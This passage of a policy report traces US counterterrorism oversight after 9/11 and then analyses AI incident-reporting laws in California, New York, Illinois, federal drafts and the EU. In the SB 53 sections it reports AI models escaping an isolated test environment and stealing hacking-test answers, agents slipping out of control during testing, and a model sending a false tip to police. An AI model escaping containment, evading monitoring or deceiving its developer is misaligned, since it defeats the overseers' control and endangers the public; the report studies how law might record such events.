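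Renewal of the surveillance power had become caught up in two disputes. House members could not agree on privacy protections, and senators objected to Bill Pulte, whom President Trump had made acting Director of National Intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*). The power was still lapsed in mid-July, when senators questioned Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee for the permanent post. *Jay Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) suggested that confirming him might make an extension possible.

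Surveillance continued, however. The privacy group EPIC pointed out that a special court had already approved the collection until March 2027, and that this approval would remain valid after the lapse. Legislators could so leave for their recess with little immediate effect. A deadline whose effects are delayed by nine months puts much less pressure on them than one that closes a car factory. Even so, renewing the power took up much of the spring in both chambers, 18 years after they created it. Most of the debate was about privacy, and relatively little was about how to prevent terrorism.

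### Budgets, fees and warnings

Only the surveillance powers had expiry dates. Congress returned to the rest of counterterrorism most regularly through the annual budget. Since 2003 the House and the Senate have each had a subcommittee for DHS spending, so the department's leaders have to defend their plans every year. The budget debates are not always about terrorism. In early 2015 DHS came within hours of running out of money because Republicans were using its budget to fight Obama's immigration policies.

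Passengers also pay for security directly, through a "September 11 Security Fee" that airlines have added to tickets since 2002. The fee was $2.50 per flight at first and has been $5.60 per one-way trip since 2014. It gives TSA some income regardless of the public mood, but it has never covered the full cost of screening, and Congress now diverts part of it to reduce the deficit. The fee probably does more to keep TSA running than to keep legislators interested, although each proposal to raise it brings the airlines back to Congress to object.

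Public warnings are much better at getting attention quickly. In March 2002 the government introduced a colour-coded scale of the terrorist threat, from green to red. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and the warnings rarely included advice on what to do. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015), a Stanford student thesis, concluded that the scale lacked credibility, while its replacement, introduced in 2011, had not yet been used to issue any warnings. DHS began publishing bulletins under the new system later in 2015.

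Warnings can also serve a legislative purpose. Two days after Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that the threat level was the "highest it's ever been", according to Legis1, a news site that covers Congress. The United States was hosting the football World Cup, which was a plausible reason for the warning, but Mullin was also asking Congress to act.

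### Eighty-eight committees

According to the 9/11 Commission's final report, DHS leaders appeared before 88 congressional committees and subcommittees. A witness had told the Commission that this was perhaps the biggest obstacle to the department's development. Later counts exceeded 100.

Hearings could start in 88 places in Congress, which gave the subject many chances to return to the government agenda. But each committee mostly examined its own part of the problem, and officials spent time preparing testimony that they could have spent on the work itself. Before the final report came out, the Heritage Foundation's *9/11 Commission's Executive Focus Ignores Half the Picture* criticised the commissioners for not examining whether Congress itself was properly organised. The commissioners later recommended that each chamber give one committee authority over homeland security. Both chambers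 set up such a committee, but the older committees kept much of their power.

*Political Limits to the Processing of Policy Problems* (May, Jochim and Pump, 2013) describes how this division shaped the early laws. Separate committees worked on their own versions of the problem, so Congress passed one law on transport security and another on bioterrorism well before it tried anything comprehensive. One advantage of the division was that no single committee could block everything.

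### The 9/11 Commission's checklist

The Commission lasted less than two years and could not make anyone follow its advice. It still shaped two major laws, the second passed three years after it closed.

Victims' families did much to bring about the 9/11 Commission. The Bush administration at first opposed an independent inquiry. Relatives of the dead lobbied Congress and rallied in Washington in June 2002, led in part by four New Jersey widows whom reporters called the "Jersey Girls". After the Commission was created, twelve relatives formed a Family Steering Committee, which sent it long lists of questions and criticised it in public when the answers disappointed them. They helped the Commission get more money and two more months, and they pressed for Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to testify publicly. Unlike the groups in Birkland's research, the families had no existing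 organisation, but politicians in both parties found it very hard to refuse them a meeting.

The 9/11 Commission's report appeared on 22 July 2004, during a presidential campaign. It made 41 recommendations and became a best seller, as American City & County's *More F's Than A's* notes. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, quickly endorsed all the recommendations, and President Bush adopted several by executive order in August. The bill to create a Director of National Intelligence stalled in November, when senior House Republicans objected that it could weaken the military's control over battlefield intelligence. Victims' families held vigils and lobbied again. The House passed the bill by 336 votes to 75 and the Senate by 89 to 2, and Bush signed it on 17 December.

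The 9/11 Commission's ten members then raised private money and carried on as the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, the Sun Journal reported. A commission's members would normally have gone back to their own careers at that point. Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006) describes Kean and Hamilton running the project with "a tiny staff" from an office in Washington. They held public sessions on what remained to be done and testified to Congress. On 5 December 2005, they graded the government on every recommendation.

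The 9/11 Public Discourse Project's *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005) gives one A-minus, for action against terrorist financing, along with 12 Bs, 9 Cs, 12 Ds, 5 Fs and two incompletes. A few lines beside each grade describe what was missing. For two of the Fs, the report also specifies which vote in Congress would raise the grade. The grade for giving emergency services enough radio frequencies would rise to C if Congress passed a pending budget bill, and the grade for allocating security grants by risk would rise to A if Congress accepted a House proposal. Kean asked reporters what the government's excuse would be if terrorists struck again before it had made the reforms.

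Falkenrath (2005), in *9/11 Commission*, pointed out that the graders were by then a private group. They published no scoring method and were hardly neutral about whether the government should take their advice. But many of their comments were easy to check. For example, they wrote that the new privacy board had no staff, office or work plan. The list was much like the tracked recommendations of air crash investigators, except that nobody had to reply to it or would update it. Indiana University's *A Guide to the Papers in the Modern Political Papers Collections* records that the project closed at the end of the month.

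Democrats campaigned in the 2006 elections on a promise to carry out the 9/11 Commission's remaining recommendations. They won both chambers of Congress and made a bill to do so the first of the new House. President Bush signed it as the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act on 3 August 2007.

| Recommendation | Grade, December 2005 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Radio frequencies for emergency services | F | A budget law in February 2006 set a handover date of 2009 |
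| Security grants allocated by risk | F | The 2007 law cut the minimum share that each state receives |
| Better checks of air passengers against watch lists | F | TSA took over the checks from airlines by the end of 2010 |
| Publication of the total intelligence budget | F | The 2007 law required it, and officials published a figure of $43.5 billion that October |
| A working privacy board | D | The 2007 law moved the board out of the White House |
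| Stronger intelligence oversight in Congress | D | Other committees kept most of the power over intelligence budgets |
| Secure identity documents | B-minus | TSA began enforcing the new standards at airports in May 2025 |

The remaining F was for the lack of common standards with allies on detaining terrorists, which depended more on the president than on Congress. Congress was much more willing to reorganise the executive than to reorganise itself. The 2007 law also ordered port authorities abroad to scan every shipping container bound for the United States by 2012. The law allows DHS to postpone that deadline, and DHS has done so repeatedly.

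The Commission had unusual advantages. Its report was unanimous, it came out just before an election, and bereaved families promoted it. Even then, some of the most resisted recommendations had to wait until the Democrats won Congress, and the list mattered because it was ready when they did. Kingdon would say that the commissioners had kept the proposals alive until the politics changed. They did this for seventeen months with a handful of staff.

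### How far did attention really change?

May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009), in *Widespread Policy Disruption*, studied 25 years of policymaking on public risks to see whether the attacks had reorganised the government's attention. Some fields changed a good deal, but in others policymakers paid attention to terrorism without doing much more. The creation of DHS also changed the involvement of federal agencies less than the size of the merger would suggest. They concluded that each field's established committees, agencies and interest groups had absorbed much of the disruption. In a companion paper, *Widespread Policy Disruption and Interest Mobilization* (2009), they found little upheaval among the interest groups in eight policy areas.

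Concentrating authority in DHS created a bottleneck. *Organizing Attention* (May, Workman and Jones, 2008) traced agencies' attention to terrorism from the 1980s until after the attacks. DHS leaders could in principle control the content and speed of policy, but in practice they could control only as much as they had time to think about.

A further study, from 2011, asked whether homeland security had become a shared purpose. May and Jochim (2012), in *Policy Regime Perspectives*, explain that it used three measures, all drawn from Congress:

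- whether agency leaders and interest groups endorsed the idea of homeland security in their testimony
- whether the mix of federal agencies taking part in policy debates changed, and how scattered their attention was
- whether new interests began to appear at the relevant hearings

The results were poor on all three. Many agencies did not accept homeland security as a goal and pursued their own, DHS did little to bring them together, and state and local groups never formed a strong constituency. The researchers called the arrangement "anemic". By contrast, May and Jochim describe the creation of EPA as an integrative force that got other agencies to attend to pollution. A likely reason is that EPA had new statutes that set deadlines and duties, whereas many of the agencies moved into DHS still had their older jobs to do.

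May and Jochim admit that, on their account, such a weak arrangement should have fallen apart. They suggest that it survived because politicians benefited from stressing the threat, and because technology contracts and grants to states had made security a business. The National Emergency Management Association's *2020 Homeland Security Grant ROI Report* (2023) supports this explanation. It uses survey answers from 40 states and 19 urban areas to defend two federal grant programmes against growing doubts about their value. Grant recipients are poor judges of whether a grant prevents terrorism, but their willingness to speak up for it suggests that the grants had built more of a constituency than the researchers saw at hearings.

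May and colleagues' evidence on interest groups is the least settled part of this work. In their 2013 article, they list terrorism among the problems with "weakly developed publics", then a few pages later place it among those with highly engaged interests. They describe their ratings as impressionistic.

### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

The focus on terrorism drew some attention away from other dangers. In the 1990s FEMA's director reported directly to the president. Inside DHS the director reported to the secretary, and the department moved FEMA's preparedness grants to another office. In July 2005 Congress's auditors reported that almost three-quarters of that year's federal grant money for emergency services went to programmes aimed mainly at terrorism.

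Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast a month later, on 29 August, and killed more than 1,300 people. Federal help was slow and badly coordinated. May and colleagues blame the "singular focus" on terrorism, and *The Disaster after 9/11*, an article in the journal *Homeland Security Affairs*, argues more broadly that the merger displaced the agencies' older missions. This explanation is persuasive but leaves out other failures. Levees built by the Army Corps of Engineers failed and flooded New Orleans, the city evacuated late, and FEMA's director had little experience of disasters.

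*Crisis in Bureaucracy*, a study of DHS's mandates, explains that politicians fight over an agency's structure because it influences how the agency later interprets its legal duties. FEMA, for example, still had a duty to prepare for hurricanes after it joined DHS, but it now belonged to a department founded to stop terrorists. Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA in October 2006 and gave its head direct access to the president during emergencies. As Baumgartner and Jones would expect, Congress turned to this neglected side of the problem only after a new disaster, Hurricane Katrina.

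### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The 9/11 Commission also worried that new security powers would erode civil liberties, so it recommended a board to safeguard them. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in the December 2004 law, but the board did not begin work until 2006. It sat inside the White House, and White House staff edited its first report so heavily that one member resigned.

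The 2007 law made the board an independent agency with five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and nobody replaced them until August 2012. During this period the Federation of American Scientists wrote that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board". Obama had nominated two people, too few for a quorum, and the Senate did not act on them.

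Once it had members, the board proved useful. In January 2014 it reported that the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 lacked a sound legal basis. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In a court brief, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls the report instrumental in Congress's work on the subject. The institute is arguing for the board's independence, so it has a reason to stress the board's influence. But the claim is credible, because the report gave members of Congress an official account of a secret programme just as they had to decide whether to renew it.

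The board lost its quorum again in early 2017, after hurrying to finish several classified reports, according to emails obtained by The Intercept (2017). It regained a quorum in 2018 but had none from 2021 to early 2022. In January 2025 Trump fired its three Democratic members, which left only Beth Williams, a Republican. Travis LeBlanc, one of those fired, told Hendrix of Tech Policy Press that the board needs at least three members to conduct business.

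LeBlanc and another former member, Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that firing them was illegal, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. That summer the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended the ruling. Its judges reasoned that the president can remove such officials at will unless a statute clearly limits that power, and that the board's statute does not, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. In November 2026, James (2026) was still urging the appeals court to protect the board, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

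The office kept publishing, and in April 2026, while Congress was debating Section 702, it issued a staff report that supported the surveillance power. A spokesperson said that rules adopted in October 2024, when the board still had a quorum, allowed such reports. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, told people not to "fall for it", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The staff's work may have been careful, but a report from an office with one member, whose colleagues the president had dismissed, could not reassure sceptics as the 2014 report had. A president can silence a board like this without abolishing it, and sometimes the Senate can too, by not voting on nominees.

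### Why terrorism was easier than pollution

The counterterrorism bodies' main opponent, al-Qaeda, had no lobbyists, whereas EPA's main opponents after 1970 were American companies with factories, employees and allies in Congress. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes the public demand for action as overpowering, and few politicians wanted to argue that the country was doing too much. Civil liberties groups did resist, mainly over surveillance, and agencies tried to protect their own powers. Airline passengers, who bore the most visible burden, had little organisation and mostly complied with security measures such as removing their shoes.

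Money was also far easier to find. By December 2005 the government had spent tens of billions of dollars it had not previously budgeted, according to Domestic Preparedness (2005). EPA mostly imposed costs on industry, while DHS bought scanners from companies and gave states money for equipment, so its budget each year had some supporters outside government. Citizens' lawsuits played a much smaller part than they had at EPA.

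New terrorist plots, as well as the new bodies, kept terrorism on the agenda. A passenger tried to light a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, British police broke up a plot to use liquid explosives in 2006, and another passenger hid a bomb in his underwear in 2009. Each plot led to new airport rules. TSA, DHS and the intelligence bodies all still exist, but counterterrorism lost some of its standing and resources as the threat to the United States seemed to recede and other priorities grew. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point dates this shift to the past several years.

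An AI incident is likely to resemble pollution more than terrorism in this respect. The companies responsible are mostly American, they employ voters and lobbyists, and safety rules cost them money.

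## What do California's incident-reporting law and its copies put on the record?

On 1 January 2026 California became the first American state to require AI companies to report their worst failures to the government, under SB 53, a law Governor Gavin Newsom had signed three months earlier. Legislators wanted public authorities to be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", according to the findings in AGORA's copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that governments risk entrenching bad rules if they regulate AI too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to collect evidence in the meantime so that later rules can be better.

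SB 53 therefore relies mostly on one of the five channels, a regular flow of new facts. California's incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, and stay there unless officials choose to pass them on, whereas NHTSA's files on car defects are public.

### Which incidents count

SB 53 requires incident reports from any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It encourages companies to report incidents with less powerful models but does not require them to, so the requirement leaves out some real dangers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local machines could drive a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this case and points out that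 developers of open models have trouble observing what goes wrong after other people download the models.

The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), if it leads to death or bodily injury
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
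- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

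The first three kinds all involve death, injury or enormous damage, which people would probably hear about anyway. Only the fourth could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, and it has several conditions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied those conditions to the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and stole the answers to a hacking test. The models had arguably deceived OpenAI, although they might simply have used every means available to solve the task. The test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception. But it was hard to argue that a theft of test answers, with no injuries and little financial loss, demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California officials later took the view that the break-in was below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026,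 *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that no AI breakout so far had clearly met that threshold.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a company has to judge whether its model used deception, and whether this made a catastrophe more likely, before it owes the state a report. Often the only way to find out would be an investigation. The company also makes this judgement itself, and it has a good commercial reason to decide that the answer is no.

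California nearly had a broader definition in SB 1047, an earlier bill by SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. It would not have required proof of deception, though a company could still have argued that a particular escape did not increase the risk. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the bill.

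### From the company to Cal OES

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both periods start when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report later. In July 2026, for example, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A false tip is not a critical safety incident, but if it had been one, the 15 days would have begun more than two months after the event.

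The report itself can be very brief. Under the reporting section of the Act, which Counsel Stack also reproduces, it must include:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons why it qualifies
- "a short and plain statement" of what happened
- whether it involved the company's internal use of a model

A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a report on an event like the Hugging Face break-in could leave unanswered. For example, officials would want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and when it planned to restart testing.

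Companies file reports through a secure website run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES, according to the agency's page on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Members of the public can use it too. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Its duties end at about the point where an air crash investigator would start work, since the reporting section does not require it to make recommendations or give it power to demand documents, interview staff or order changes.

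Cal OES or the Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Since they have no duty to send it, news of a serious incident could reach legislators within days or not for a year.

### The yearly summary

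Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request government documents. The public will instead depend on a yearly summary, which Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the governor from 1 January 2027. It will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the previous summary. The state's register of such reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the summary as due every January, with no end date.

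The annual summary is SB 53's closest equivalent to an action-forcing provision, because Cal OES has to produce it whether or not AI is in the news. But legislators do not have to hold a hearing or reply, and the Act sets no penalty for a late summary. The Council on Environmental Quality's annual reports had the same weakness. The yearly error rates for improper payments held Congress's attention better, and Cal OES's summary could do something similar if its numbers were informative.

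California's law may put little on the record at first, because the summary covers only events that meet the statutory definition. If Cal OES applies the definition as the state did to the Hugging Face break-in, the first edition will omit the best-known AI incident of 2026 and probably most of the others. A summary with few or no entries might embarrass legislators into widening the definition, but it would also let a company claim that the state had recorded no critical incidents.

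### Internal use, whistleblowers and definitions

Large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company tells the agency in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule". Internal use matters because companies often run their most capable models, with fewer safeguards, before the public has access.

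SB 53 requires these summaries more often than any other information, and they are also among the most closely held. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that lets officials pass documents to legislators mentions incident reports and whistleblower reports but not these summaries, and the yearly publication does not cover them. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions in state laws because information about unreleased models may be what federal security officials need most.

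SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* limits "covered employee" to someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so an engineer who notices a problem while doing other work may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. But the Act defines a critical safety incident more broadly for whistleblowers than for companies. The whistleblower definition includes a theft of model weights that causes only property damage, so an employee could have grounds to report an event that the company could lawfully leave unreported. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency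 Law for Frontier Models*.

The Act requires regular reviews of some of its definitions, but not of "critical safety incident", the definition that caused trouble in 2026. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and recommend changes. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the aim is to keep the range of companies covered in line with the technology. Officials may still comment on the definition of "critical safety incident".

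A large developer that fails to report an incident, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own published safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A million dollars is very little to a company of this size, but the publicity and disclosed documents from a court case could harm it far more.

### New York and Illinois

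New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way as California's law. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, says the three laws look deliberately coordinated, with each state adding a layer.

| State and law | Time to report most incidents | Reporting duty starts | Main difference |
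|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | January 2026 | Cal OES receives reports and summarises them yearly |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Start of 2027 | A new office, DIGIT, monitors incidents and enforces the law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Start of 2027 | Independent auditors check companies' safety practices |

Shorter deadlines will get reports to officials sooner, but they do not bring in more kinds of incident. The three states share a definition, so an event that falls below California's threshold is likely to fall below the other two states' as well. New York's office could become a stronger standing body than Cal OES because it is responsible for both monitoring and enforcement. However, Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies and individuals a reason to avoid reporting. They want the state to make reporting less burdensome and to set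 standards for what a report contains, because no accepted standards for AI incidents exist yet.

The Illinois audits may reveal failures that a company would not report, because an outsider checks its practices whether or not anything has gone wrong. But an auditor who examines procedures could easily miss a particular escape, and the company still decides whether that escape meets the definition of a reportable incident.

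Supporters see these laws as a first step. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That makes it more important that someone can adjust the rules. Arnold and Llerena would let agencies refine the scope of reporting by regulation, so that legislators need not amend the law after each surprise. SB 53's reporting section authorises Cal OES to make regulations only about federal substitutes for California's reports.

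### The Midas Project's complaints

SB 53's first public test concerned safety frameworks. The Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that the commitments in a framework are legally binding.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the rating should have triggered special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could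 also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. In a new framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The group found no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and alleged at least three violations of the Act. OpenAI had assessed the later models under an older framework that has no category for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it was "confident" in its compliance. This complaint is easier to check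 than the first because it depends less on what a phrase means. By early December, neither complaint had led to a publicly announced penalty under SB 53.

The Midas Project could make both complaints because companies have to publish their frameworks. It had no comparable way to check whether OpenAI should have filed an incident report or had filed one. McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarm" oversight depends on outsiders being able to see problems, and SB 53 lets them see what companies have promised but very few of the incidents that occur.

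### What else happened to SB 53 in 2026

California sued OpenAI on 15 November. The announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without proper safeguards. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption, but not SB 53. It also discloses that OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the public had not learned from any Cal OES report.

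State lawyers had subpoenaed OpenAI for details, and they complain that it sent little beyond public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI will be able to contest these allegations. Even so, the case put more about the company's testing failures on the public record than SB 53's reporting system did in its first eleven months. The court's timetable will also keep bringing the subject back to officials for some time.

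The public cannot tell how many incident reports Cal OES received in 2026, and there is little evidence about its capacity to handle them. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the expert report behind the Act, told CalMatters in 2025 that the law's effect would depend heavily on the responsible agencies and their resources. Cal OES has since recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who contributed to *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford. Technical staff could help the agency notice patterns across reports, but they would still have only the information companies chose to include.

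Several parties want to amend the Act, including OpenAI, which asked for broader safeguards in August (Chen, 2026). On 18 November the Governor of California (2026) published recommendations that would expand incident reporting and have the state set baseline safety standards. They would also let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Governor Newsom had recently signed two related bills, SB 813 on organisations that verify AI safety and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors, but neither rewrites SB 53's definition of an incident.

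The recommendations are not law. The new Legislature convenes on 7 December 2026, and Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will probably decide what happens to any bill. Newsom's office attributes the recommendations to dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests and to worries about AI that improves itself. The Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES while drafting the recommendations but finished before the first yearly summary was due. News coverage, company disclosures and outside experts had already put the Act's weaknesses on the state's agenda.

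### Does confidentiality bury incidents?

The argument against confidential reports is that outsiders cannot act on incidents they never learn about. CalMatters noted before the Act took effect that the yearly summary will not reveal which models were involved, and that even legislators may receive reports with trade secrets removed. Arnold and Llerena add that academics, AI company employees and online sceptics supplied much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face break-in within days, because they could discuss it in public. If the break-in had only been counted in an annual total, outsiders could not have asked OpenAI about it or noticed that a similar incident had happened there before.

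Defenders of confidentiality reply that companies will be more honest in private. Hoefer explains that a frank report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when the company found out. Those details could help prevent another incident, but they could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove negligence. A company that expects its report to appear in a newspaper or a courtroom has a strong incentive to let lawyers remove the useful parts. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Aviation has long used a similar arrangement for near misses.

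This argument is strong for near misses, which officials might never hear about otherwise. It is weaker for SB 53, because most of the incidents companies must report involve deaths, injuries or vast damage, and the short, plain statement required leaves little room for candour. The reporting section also lacks the protection companies would value most, since it offers no safe harbour and keeps reports from journalists but not from the Attorney General, who can sue the company. The public therefore loses access to the reports, with little reason to expect them to be franker. Cal OES could keep detailed accounts private while publishing each incident's date and the company's name, but the Act currently requires the yearly summary to be anonymous.

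GovAI's other recommendations would do more to keep an incident on the agenda. It wants companies to report near misses and incidents during training and testing, and independent investigators to examine the most serious ones. Companies would then have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them. That would give California something like tracked recommendations, which its present system lacks.

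### Federal preemption

Congress can override state laws with federal law, which is called preemption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since then. It was still doing so in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

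The most detailed proposal in Congress is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. It would preempt state regulation of AI for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. It would also give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and make it responsible for licensing independent auditors of AI companies.

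According to LawAI, Section 111 of the draft would impose federal incident-reporting duties similar to those in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also finds that the draft closely follows the state laws, but considers its future uncertain. The House Democratic Commission on AI refused to support it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum, so states could not respond to new dangers. Congress has not passed the draft, and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly required companies to report AI breakouts.

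Federal agencies have published a broader definition of an incident than California's, but only as voluntary guidance. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued practices for incidents during AI training and testing. Hoefer explains that the guidance covers significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is harmed. It also covers near misses. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fit this definition easily.

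SB 53 has an unusual provision that lets Cal OES accept federal rules, or even a guidance document, as a substitute if the reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A company could then choose to follow the federal version, and breaking it would violate SB 53, so even voluntary guidance could become binding on a company that opted in. But the federal version need not require any report to California, so Cal OES might have fewer incidents to include in its summary.

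A federal law could affect the government agenda more if it copied the duty to report but omitted a regular published account. It could also improve on SB 53 by covering near misses and sending Congress a named, public summary. New York and Illinois have the least time to show that their versions are worthwhile, since their reporting duties do not begin until 2027.

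## What can the EU AI Office do after an incident?

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers than Cal OES. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU and to test the models. The Commission can also order changes to a model, take it off the market and fine its developer. But officials don't have to use most of these powers after an incident, and the AI Act rarely sets a deadline for deciding.

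### Two duties to report

The Act requires AI providers to report serious incidents under two articles. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their providers report to the AI Office. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or protects a power grid. Their providers report to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on sale are safe.

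The definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces. It covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
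- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than California's. A single serious injury is enough, whatever the model did to cause it, and property damage well below $1 billion can count. But it still requires harm, so a near miss does not qualify.

For models, the Act itself requires only that companies report "without undue delay". The precise time limits come from the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral have signed it and Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

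| | Models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
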